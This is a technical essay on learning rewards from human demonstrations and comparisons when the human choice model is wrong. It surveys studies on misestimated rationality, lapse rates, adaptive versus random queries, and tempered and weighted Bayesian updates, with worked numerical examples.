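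| β for choosing queries | β for interpreting answers | Demonstrations 0.1, comparisons 10, default 1 | Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, default 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Correct | Default | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Default | Correct | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Default | Default | 1.10 | 0.62 |

When comparisons are very reliable, the default of 1 makes the robot ask for demonstrations, which are almost random. Even if it interprets them correctly, it learns very little, so it always compromises. If it uses the default both to choose queries and to interpret the answers, it does worse than if it had ignored the person and always compromised. A robot that asks for comparisons can underestimate their reliability and still do well, because five consistent answers are enough to convince it.

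When demonstrations are more reliable than comparisons, the robot asks for demonstrations under both the correct β and the default of 10. The queries are the same, so the default can only do harm through how the robot interprets the demonstrations. If three demonstrations favor one reward function and two favor another, the robot using the default is nearly certain of the first, when it should be 73% sure.

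Ghosal and colleagues also tested a default β that was too high for every kind of feedback, in a setting where comparisons were the most reliable kind. Using the correct β then mattered a lot for choosing queries, and it mattered more for interpreting feedback than it had when the default was too low for comparisons.

They found that the most informative kind of feedback depends on β even when β is the same for all kinds. A demonstration lets people choose from every possible path, so someone reliable can show the robot what they care about without the robot having to guess what to ask. But someone unreliable will often pick one of the many paths that reveal little. A comparison leaves those paths out, so it provides more information when β is low.

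### Why overestimating β does more harm

In tests with randomly chosen queries, Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β increased regret much more than assuming too low a β. When the assumed β is too high, the robot gives each answer too much weight, and a single mistaken answer can almost rule out the true reward. Assuming too low a β increased the error in the reward weights but hardly affected the robot's behaviour.

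They also argue that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a best fit whatever β the robot assumes. This is not true in general. If A beats B by 0.1 under the true reward and by 2 under another candidate, the other candidate makes the person more likely to choose A. The evidence for preferring a low β therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

In the experiments that separate the two steps, the simulated people are Boltzmann-rational, so the only error is in β. The robot can also choose between kinds of feedback. A robot that can only ask for comparisons can't make the damaging mistake of requesting the wrong kind, although a wrong β would still change which comparisons it chooses.

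In a user study on the same kind of grid, Ghosal and colleagues gave each of seven people five rewards to pursue and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons per reward. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard, with slippery controls and six moves a second. A robot that estimated β from a person's feedback on the other four rewards learned better than one that assumed β = 1. The difference was clearest when the robot selected from both kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001), smaller with demonstrations alone (p = 0.02), and not significant with comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

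The study changed β at both steps together, so it can't show which change produced the benefit. People had also given all their feedback before the robot selected from it, and the 35 trials came from only seven people.

### How much damage interpretation can do alone

Several other studies measure what happens when a learner misinterprets demonstrations. They involve no adaptive queries, so they provide evidence about only one of the two steps.

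In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational people by changing the Bellman update one part at a time. This formula computes the value of a situation from its immediate reward and the value of what follows. For example, a short-sighted person gives too little weight to later rewards, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour in small random environments and computed an exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards.

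The experiments measured the posterior's log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true reward. Lower is better, and a learner that gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score 4.16. When the learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, its score could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The increase in loss from wrongly assuming this model was much larger than the differences in loss between kinds of irrationality when the learner modelled each correctly.

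One of their examples is a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A short-sighted person goes to the bottom because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the top. The Boltzmann learner assumes the person considered both and concludes that the top reward can't be much larger than the bottom one. More behaviour of this kind would make the learner more confident in the same mistake.

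When the learner had the correct model of the human, however, it could learn more from irrational people than from rational ones. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave the learner 0.004 nats of information, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave it 0.696 nats, half of what it needed to identify the reward. This driver went off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, so the behaviour differed between rewards.

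Something similar happens with comparisons. If a person always picks the better option, their choices reveal only which option is better. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks the worse option, but less often when the difference is larger, so the inconsistency in their choices also reveals how much better one option is. The learner can use this information only if its model of the inconsistency is right.

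Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a learner that knew the kind of irrationality but not its degree still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Ghosal and colleagues later simulated people who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience. The average regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.05 with the correct model (standard errors were about 0.1).

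Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, studied errors that repeat. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. Given the person's reward, the Boltzmann model still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones. In some environments it predicted people's behaviour no better than a random baseline. Their alternative assumes that people choose a policy and stick to it, and it predicted the behaviour of real players in a cooking game far more accurately. They tested prediction with a known reward, so the experiment does not measure how much reward inference would improve.

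### When a small error in the model stays small

These results could mean that reward learning needs an almost perfect model of people. Hong and colleagues proved a theorem about demonstrations that gives this interpretation some support. In the worst case, even with an almost perfect model, the squared error in the reward can be more than half the largest possible.

In their example, the human takes a single action between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter θ is also between 0 and 1. The higher θ is, the more the human likes actions near 1. The true human matches the Boltzmann model except when θ is below 0.001. The human is then a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the one action in the dataset. The interval can be so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes. If the observed action is near 1, the learner infers that θ is high, but a learner with the correct model would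 attribute the action to this attraction and infer that θ is almost 0.

The paper's more reassuring theorem limits the expected squared error to 2/c times the average divergence, where c is the minimum curvature of the log-probability in the reward parameters. For comparisons, c depends on the queries. If the weight on speed lies between 0 and 2 and β = 1, 2/c is 18 for questions with a gap of 1.2 between the routes and 90 for questions with a gap of 3. A learner that selects its queries therefore also affects how strong the guarantee is.

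The guarantee can be very weak. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence using the difference between the model's discount factor and the person's, which set how much later rewards count. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 in the model and 0.9 in the person, their formula allows a divergence of 900 nats, which places practically no limit on the error.

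Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than this bound. In three gridworlds, where simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future, the reward error grew steadily with the divergence. They found the same pattern in the game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer a player's intended landing spot.

They also recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The learner modelled the human as a mixture of this program and a near-optimal player. Its reward error fell as the program's share increased, which shows that moving the model directly towards human behaviour helps. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an attempt to improve the model fixes one bias and leaves another, as a real attempt might.

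### Options the person never considered

The shopper who notices only one packet of peanuts illustrates a different error, in which the robot is wrong about the available options. Freedman and colleagues simulated this with demonstrations in four 20 × 20 gridworlds containing lava. They drew random sets of paths for the person to choose from and for the robot to assume, with 24 cases of each kind. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options:

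| Could the person choose the best path? | Paths the robot assumed were available | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | 0.00 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so the robot usually behaved as well as it would have with the correct options. The high average in the bottom row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7. These can happen when the person has only bad paths and picks the least bad, but the robot assumes a set in which that path is the worst. The robot then infers that the person prefers long paths through lava.

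The averages near zero in the upper rows partly reflect how Freedman and colleagues drew the sets. If the person would pick the same path from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Since both orders were equally likely, the gains and losses cancel. Real mistakes need not be symmetrical. In a separate test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered stopping elsewhere, and the regret was 0.67.

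### Adaptive questions after misleading demonstrations

A person comparing two options sees both but may still overlook some of their features. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues combined this kind of oversight with adaptive queries. Their simulated person first gives ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two features, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a bystander. A standard learner assumes the person attended to every feature, so its posterior is misleading about the neglected ones. The learner then uses that posterior as its prior for choosing comparisons.

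Their method instead detects which features the person neglected in the demonstrations and replaces the prior for those features with a flat one. It also pulls the weights of apparently irrelevant features towards zero. The learner's questions are then mostly about the neglected features. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the reward of the paths it selected was 13.0% higher than the standard learner's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

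So a wrong model of demonstrations can waste adaptive queries, because the learner uses them to correct its prior. But the simulated answers to the comparisons follow the learner's choice model exactly, so the experiment shows how well good questions can correct an earlier error and does not test what happens if the answers also violate the model.

Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The corrected prior improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about (both p < 0.001). All four conditions used adaptive queries, so the study does not compare adaptive queries with random ones.

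When an explanation tells a person to focus on one feature, the robot also assumes that they ignore all the others when they answer. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance several, so some answers may not have fitted this assumption. Even when simulated people followed the instruction perfectly, the explanations eventually became a disadvantage if only one feature had been neglected, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

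### Selected and random comparisons for language models

Since 2025, researchers working on language models have mostly studied whether selected comparisons train a better model than random ones. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, selected pairs of replies by the Fisher information they provide about the last layer of a reward model. This favours pairs with varied features and moderate differences in reward. Shen, Sun and Ton report that this method outperformed other selection methods on several models and datasets, and that comparing replies to different prompts improved results further.

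But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from selecting queries carefully in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices between its own replies without a separate reward model. It suggests that careful selection helped little because the models had already learned so much and produced such varied replies. The study tested one selection strategy, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. *ActiveDPO* (2025) says that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models, and should also do so on very noisy data.

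*ActiveDPO* also shows that the best data depends on the model. Two versions of a small model, Gemma-2B, were trained on the same three sets of comparisons, and one set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. A set of queries that suits one learner may therefore be a poor choice for another, even when the answers are identical.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) had clearer success on a related task, training a model to judge individual steps of a solution. Training on 256,000 selected examples gave consistently better results than training on the same number of random ones. The labels were for individual steps instead of choices between pairs, so the result does not directly concern the Bradley–Terry model.

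*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used choices that people really made, from Anthropic's HH dataset of comparisons between an assistant's replies. It trained reward models on batches of 50 selected comparisons, with random selection as one of the baselines, and repeated this over 50 random splits of the data. In one test, each reward model picked the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models graded the picks. This test can't detect errors that the graders share with the models they grade.

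Win rates and grades of this kind measure whether a model picks good replies. They don't show that a reward model is calibrated, because an overconfident one can still rank replies correctly.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) addresses more directly how selection affects a wrong model. In its setting, a language model answers comparisons in place of people, and the paper warns that selecting comparisons can expose errors that cancel out under the normal mix.

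Suppose people choose the more helpful of two replies 73% of the time, while the judge chooses it 81% of the time for code and 65% for letters. If half the questions are about code and half about letters, the judge's average is also 73%, and a learner that fits one value to all the answers correctly estimates a reward difference of about 1. If the learner asks four in five of its questions about letters, the average falls to 68% and the estimate to 0.76. The estimate falls even though the judge hasn't changed, because the selected questions no longer balance the judge's errors on code and letters.

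### How much direct evidence there is

Few experiments combine adaptive comparison queries with a choice model that the answers are known to violate. One example is the gamble simulations by Sloman and colleagues, in which adaptive queries led to worse predictions than random ones. Another is the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, but these test only a wrong β and use several kinds of feedback. Both studies use simulated people.

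The studies with real people provide weaker evidence. The seven participants in the β study gave their feedback before the robot selected from it, and the twelve in the October 2026 study never received random queries. Experiments on recorded human choices, such as those in the HH dataset, probably use a wrong choice model, since people are unlikely to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. But without knowing people's true answer probabilities, one can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from the selected queries.

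Chan and colleagues explain that such experiments are difficult because checking a learned reward requires knowing what a person really wants, and inferring that from behaviour requires assumptions about the person's irrationality. Both user studies avoided this problem by telling people which goals to pursue. This gave the experimenters a correct answer to compare the learned reward with, but people may apply a stated list of goals more consistently than they weigh their own competing wishes.

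## What a learner can do when the model may be wrong

Telling people which goals to pursue, as those user studies did, is also a way to repair the choice model, because it shows how people answer when the learner knows the reward. A designer who distrusts the model can repair it, test it, change how the learner updates on answers, or change which questions the learner asks. These options differ in how much of the argument for ignoring the selection rule they preserve.

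### Repairing the choice model

A learner with a larger model still updates by Bayes' rule. The selection rule still cancels, and if the new model contains the person's true answer probabilities, the original justification fully applies again.

The smallest fix is to estimate β. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues collected 20 pieces of feedback on four known rewards and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. Fitting β also helped when they were short-sighted or gave too much weight to intense moments. It didn't help with optimists, whose best-fitting β varied more from one reward to another.

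Calibration can also introduce an error. Suppose the learner calibrates β for the person who flips a coin 10% of the time, using a known weight of 2 and questions with a speed gap of 3. The coin flips lower the estimate of β to 0.48. If the learner then uses questions with a gap of 1 to estimate the person's own weight, which is also 2, it will get 3.5. It would have gotten the correct answer by using a gap of 1 in both stages.

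A better repair for this person is to add a lapse rate λ, so that the chance of choosing the faster route is

λ/2 + (1 − λ) σ(θg).

The learner now has two unknowns, and one gap can't determine both. All of these combinations predict the same answers at the gap of 1.63 where the adaptive learner settled:

| Lapse rate λ | Weight θ | Faster route, gap 1 | Faster route, gap 1.63 | Faster route, gap 6 |
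|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 81.3% | 91.7% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 1.67 | 82.5% | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| **10%** | **2.00** | **84.3%** | **91.7%** | **95.0%** |
| 15% | 2.84 | 87.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% |

Questions with a gap of 6 let the learner estimate λ, because an attentive person would almost never get them wrong. Once the learner knows λ, questions with a gap near 1 provide the most information about θ. With 200 questions of each kind, the standard deviation is about 0.03 for λ and 0.30 for θ. The interval for θ is nearly three times as wide as the lapse-free learner's after 400 questions, but it is centred close to 2.

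The lapse-free learner won't ask these questions. At a weight of 1.47, its model predicts that the person will choose the slower route once in about 6,800 questions with a gap of 6, but the person actually does so once in 20. Based on that prediction, the learner estimates that an answer would provide less than a thirtieth of the information available at a gap of 1.63.

### What perception research adds

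Psychologists have the same problem with psychometric functions, which relate the strength of a stimulus to the chance of a given response. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that adaptive procedures usually give no information about the top of this curve, where lapses show up.

A learner whose model includes a lapse rate may still not choose queries that measure it. *ALINE* (2025) presents a neural network that chooses stimuli to estimate whichever parameters the experimenter names. In simulations, the network chose easy, extreme stimuli to estimate lapses and guessing, but stimuli near the threshold to estimate the threshold and slope. QUEST+, an established method that targets all four parameters together, did worse on lapses and guessing because the threshold and slope dominated its choice of stimuli. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative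 psychometric functions with lapses*, include lapses in the model, but one of their two selection methods scores stimuli only by what they reveal about the weights.

The added lapse rate may also be the wrong repair. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that errors on easy trials can come from the influence of earlier trials, without random responding. A constant λ would then misdescribe the person, and the error would depend on the order of the learner's questions. Lapses may also depend on the stakes. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses a theoretical model to simulate choices at four levels of incentive, and the fitted error rate at the extremes falls from about 21% to 1% as the incentive rises. If people behave like this, stark questions could make them look more attentive than they are on ordinary ones.

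Estimates can be biased even when the model is correct. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022) finds that adaptive selection preserves the estimates' large-sample properties but biases them in small samples, especially the estimate of the slope. The slope corresponds to the weight θ here.

### More flexible noise and links

Letting β vary between questions can fix the model in the example of the three routes. People may compare two versions of the same motorway much more reliably than they compare a motorway with a coast road. Suppose β is 110 for the two motorways and 1 for the other pairs, the coast road is worth 0.405 more than the free motorway, and the toll lowers the motorway's value by 0.02. The model then predicts probabilities of 60%, 90% and 60.5%, almost exactly the true ones, and ranks the coast road first whichever pairs the learner asks about most.

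This flexibility needs limits, because with a separate, unrestricted β for every pair, the answers would show only which option in each pair was better, not by how much. A designer can instead make β depend on how similar the options are, or give each person their own β and lapse rate, drawn from a population distribution.

The learner can also put a prior on the link, the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice, and assume only that the link is increasing. Suppose the coin-flipper chooses the faster route 84.3% of the time when two routes differ by 1 in speed, and the quieter route equally often when they differ by 4 in quiet. A unit of speed then matters four times as much as a unit of quiet, whatever the link. But the answers no longer determine the overall scale of the rewards, and no increasing link can describe the three routes. A flexible prior over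 functions can also be unintentionally informative, as in the Robins–Ritov problem.

All these repairs require someone to guess what kind of fault the model has. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, warns that even some very complex models can be misspecified, and that a model shouldn't lose useful structure or become hard to interpret for the sake of flexibility.

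### Checks that replay the selection rule

A designer can also leave the posterior as it is and test the model separately. The usual test is a posterior predictive check, which simulates records from the fitted model. The simulation has to rerun the selection rule on the simulated answers. Otherwise, as Gelman points out in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, the resulting p-value isn't the probability it is supposed to be.

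Some checks of the model depend less than others on the rule used to select queries. If an answer is coded as 1 for A and 0 otherwise, the difference between it and the predicted probability of A averages zero under a correct model, whatever the earlier queries and answers were. The total of these differences therefore averages zero under every selection rule, although its spread can still depend on the rule. The average share of A answers can change with the rule even when the model is correct.

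Replaying the query-selection rule wouldn't reveal the coin-flipper's lapses, because the simulated records would look like the real one. Detecting the lapses requires questions that the learner would not have selected.

### Holding back random questions

The designer can test the model on questions drawn at random, keeping their answers out of the posterior until the test is over. Suppose the gaps in these questions are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and the learner's weight is 1.47. Over the whole range, the model predicts that the person will choose the slower route 7.9% of the time, and the true figure is 10.2%. That difference is hard to detect. It is easier to detect for gaps above 3, where the model predicts 0.3% and the true figure is 5%.

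The designer could decide in advance to reject the model if the person chooses the slower route at least twice at gaps above 3. With 155 random questions, this test has a 90% chance of finding the fault. Its chance of a false alarm is between 2% and 3%, allowing for the uncertainty in the weight. Other tests at the 5% level need very different numbers:

| Test questions | What the test compares | Questions needed for a 90% chance of detection |
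|---|---|---|
| All at a gap of 1.63 | Share choosing the slower route | No number is enough |
| All at a gap of 1 | Share choosing the slower route | About 1,700 |
| Random gaps from 0 to 6 | Overall share choosing the slower route | About 1,260 |
| Random gaps from 0 to 6 | Slower routes chosen at gaps above 3 | About 155 |
| All at a gap of 6 | Whether the person ever chooses the slower route | 45 |

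The questions with a gap of 6 are the most efficient, but only for someone who already suspects lapses. Random questions can reveal faults nobody thought of, though the designer still has to choose a comparison that shows them.

Test questions drawn from the target distribution most easily reveal the faults that matter most in use. A robot whose everyday decisions all involve a gap of 1 would need about 1,700 questions to find this fault, but its predictions for those decisions are wrong by only three percentage points. This holds only if the target distribution stays the same.

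Perception researchers use a targeted version called catch trials, which are easy trials that make up a fixed share of the total and don't affect the adaptive procedure. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made no errors in 16 catch trials. That is weak evidence of perfect attention, because a person who lapses 10% of the time would still have a 44% chance of making no errors.

A Bayesian learner can hold back answers for testing without biasing the posterior, provided that the designer picks the test questions before seeing their answers and no later query depends on those answers. The learner loses their information only temporarily, since it can add the answers after the test. The larger objection is that a failed test doesn't identify the correct model, so the designer still has to repair the model or stop trusting the posterior.

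### Raising the likelihood to a power

A different response is to make each answer count for less by raising the likelihood to a power, as in the simplest update of Barlas and colleagues. The resulting tempered posterior is proportional to

p(θ) × L(θ)^η,

where η, the learning rate, is usually between 0 and 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) support it with an experiment in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated data whose true average was zero everywhere, but half the points were exactly at the origin and the other half had random noise. Their learner assumed equal noise everywhere and considered polynomials of degree 0 to 50. A flat line was the best model available, yet standard Bayes fitted a wiggly curve to 100 points and predicted badly. In similar experiments, the posterior shifted toward more complex models as the data grew. Their method,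 SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well different values predict each data point from the earlier ones. In the 100-point experiment, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well.

The data in that experiment were independent, with no adaptive queries, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data. Barlas and colleagues tested a case closer to reward learning, in which a simulated agent answered ten adaptive questions by choosing between pairs of baskets of goods. Using η = 0.6 for both updates and question selection gave low error whether the model was right or wrong. But in their drug experiment, η = 0.2 made predictions worse as data accumulated under a wrong model. They note that few methods exist for choosing η before there are any data.

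Tempering works best when the learner's only mistake is counting the evidence too many times. If a person repeats one remembered answer ten times, η = 1/10 restores the correct odds. In the earlier example with two opposed candidate rewards, η = 1/3 exactly corrects for assuming β = 3 when the true β is 1.

Raising the likelihood to a power η does much less for the coin-flipper, because it doesn't move the likelihood's peak, so the estimate stays near 1.47. After 400 questions, the 95% interval would include the true weight only if η were below about 0.17, and after 1,600 questions only if it were below 0.04. A learner would have no reason in the data to choose an η that small. Some methods choose η to match how much the estimate varies in repeated samples, but at a single gap the ordinary posterior already matches that variation. SafeBayes chooses a small η only when the posterior fails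 to concentrate, and here the posterior concentrates well.

Replacing the log-likelihood with another loss can change the estimate. The log-likelihood heavily penalises a confident prediction that turns out wrong, so a few lapses on easy questions have a large effect. With half the questions at a gap of 1 and half at a gap of 3, maximising the log-likelihood gives a weight of 1.19, while minimising the squared difference between each answer and its predicted probability gives 1.62. But at a single gap, both losses are lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so both give 1.47.

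### Is a tempered posterior still Bayesian?

Jewson describes a justification by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker that doesn't require any θ to be true. They showed that the ordinary posterior is the distribution over θ that minimises

expected loss on the data + divergence from the prior,

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Multiplying the loss by η gives the tempered posterior. A Bayesian who accepts this trade-off as the purpose of updating can use either one.

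With a fixed η, the selection rule still cancels, because a constant raised to a power is still a constant. Proportional likelihoods still lead to the same conclusion. But setting η by considering repeated samples makes the result depend on the sampling plan again.

Tempering also removes the guarantee that the learner's expected belief after a question equals its current belief. With η = 0.5, the probability of the speed reward starts at 50%, but its average after the first coffee question would be 49.3% under the learner's own predictions. The shift is small, but a strict Bayesian would object to any predictable shift.

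### Weighting answers towards the target distribution

The learner can also give each answer its own power. If w(q) is how common a query is in the target distribution divided by how likely the learner was to ask it, the weighted likelihood is

P(a₁ | q₁, θ)^w(q₁) × … × P(aₙ | qₙ, θ)^w(qₙ).

With enough answers, the weighted estimate approaches the parameter that fits best over the target distribution rather than over the questions asked. Tang and colleagues mention earlier work in which such weights, estimated from data, were effective.

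Weighting violates the likelihood principle because the selection rule no longer cancels. Suppose two learners have the same answers to the same questions, but one was certain to ask a particular question and the other had a 10% chance of asking it. The second learner gives that answer ten times as much weight, so the two can reach different conclusions.

Suppose the coin-flipper's robot faces only decisions with a gap of 1, but asks nine in ten of its questions at a gap of 1.63 and the rest at a gap of 1. The ordinary posterior centres on about 1.49, whereas the best weight for the robot's decisions is 1.68. Weighting the answers recovers 1.68 by counting each answer at a gap of 1 ten times and ignoring the others.

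After 400 questions, the weighted estimate therefore depends on only 40 answers. Its standard deviation is 0.43, compared with 0.11 without weights, so it is usually less accurate than the biased estimate for the robot's decisions. It becomes more accurate on average only after about 1,900 questions. The weighted posterior is also overconfident. Its standard deviation is 0.14 because it counts 40 answers as 400, so it needs tempering too. If the learner had asked only at 1.63, it would have had no answers to weight.

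A Bayesian could refuse to weight the answers for several reasons. If the model is correct, all 400 answers are evidence about the same θ, and weighting discards most of them without any benefit. Weighting also makes the result depend on how the robot will be used, although moving a robot to a different town doesn't change how much its owner cares about speed. If the designer knows that the model fits badly, a better model would use all the answers.

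The reply is that when no θ is true, the learner has to choose a compromise, and with the ordinary posterior, the question-selection rule determines that compromise. Jewson describes a justification that lets the designer define the loss on the target distribution instead. On this view, the weighted posterior guides a particular set of decisions and shouldn't be read as a belief about what the person wants. This defence seems reasonable for a robot with a fixed job if the log contains enough representative questions.

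### Choosing questions that hedge

A learner can prevent some of the damage from a wrong model by choosing better queries, and with ordinary Bayesian updating it can still ignore how it chose them. Tang and colleagues propose a rule that favours representative queries. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The learner picks a way of choosing queries, and an opponent then replaces the assumed model with the worst alternative within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of it.

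The solution combines a tempered posterior with a more cautious version of expected information gain. The designer must choose the tempering exponent, like a prior, before seeing any data. With an exponent of ½, the score of the first coffee question falls from 0.30 to 0.17 bits, while that of the starker question falls only from 0.87 to 0.66 bits. The cautious score therefore favours stark questions more strongly than the standard score does.

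This advantage fades late in learning. When the remaining candidates are close together, each question's cautious score is approximately its ordinary score times the exponent, so the ranking stays the same. A learner that used the cautious score for the coin-flipper would still settle on a gap near 1.63, because the score protects against a generally less informative world but doesn't make the learner look for one specific fault.

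Barlas and colleagues tested whether robust question selection adds anything to a robust update. When they searched for two signal sources using corrupted measurements, a learner that used the generalised loss for both question selection and updates did better than one that used it only for updates. In the drug experiment, their method did worse than the standard one when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly.

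The simplest precaution is to choose a fixed share of questions at random. If the person never lapses, drawing the gap at random between 0 and 6 for one question in five reduces the information gained by about 14%. After 775 questions, the learner has the 155 random ones needed for the test above, including enough with large gaps to start estimating a lapse rate. But if the designer skips the test and adds those answers to the posterior that assumes no lapses, the estimated weight falls from 1.47 to about 1.3, even further below the true value of 2.
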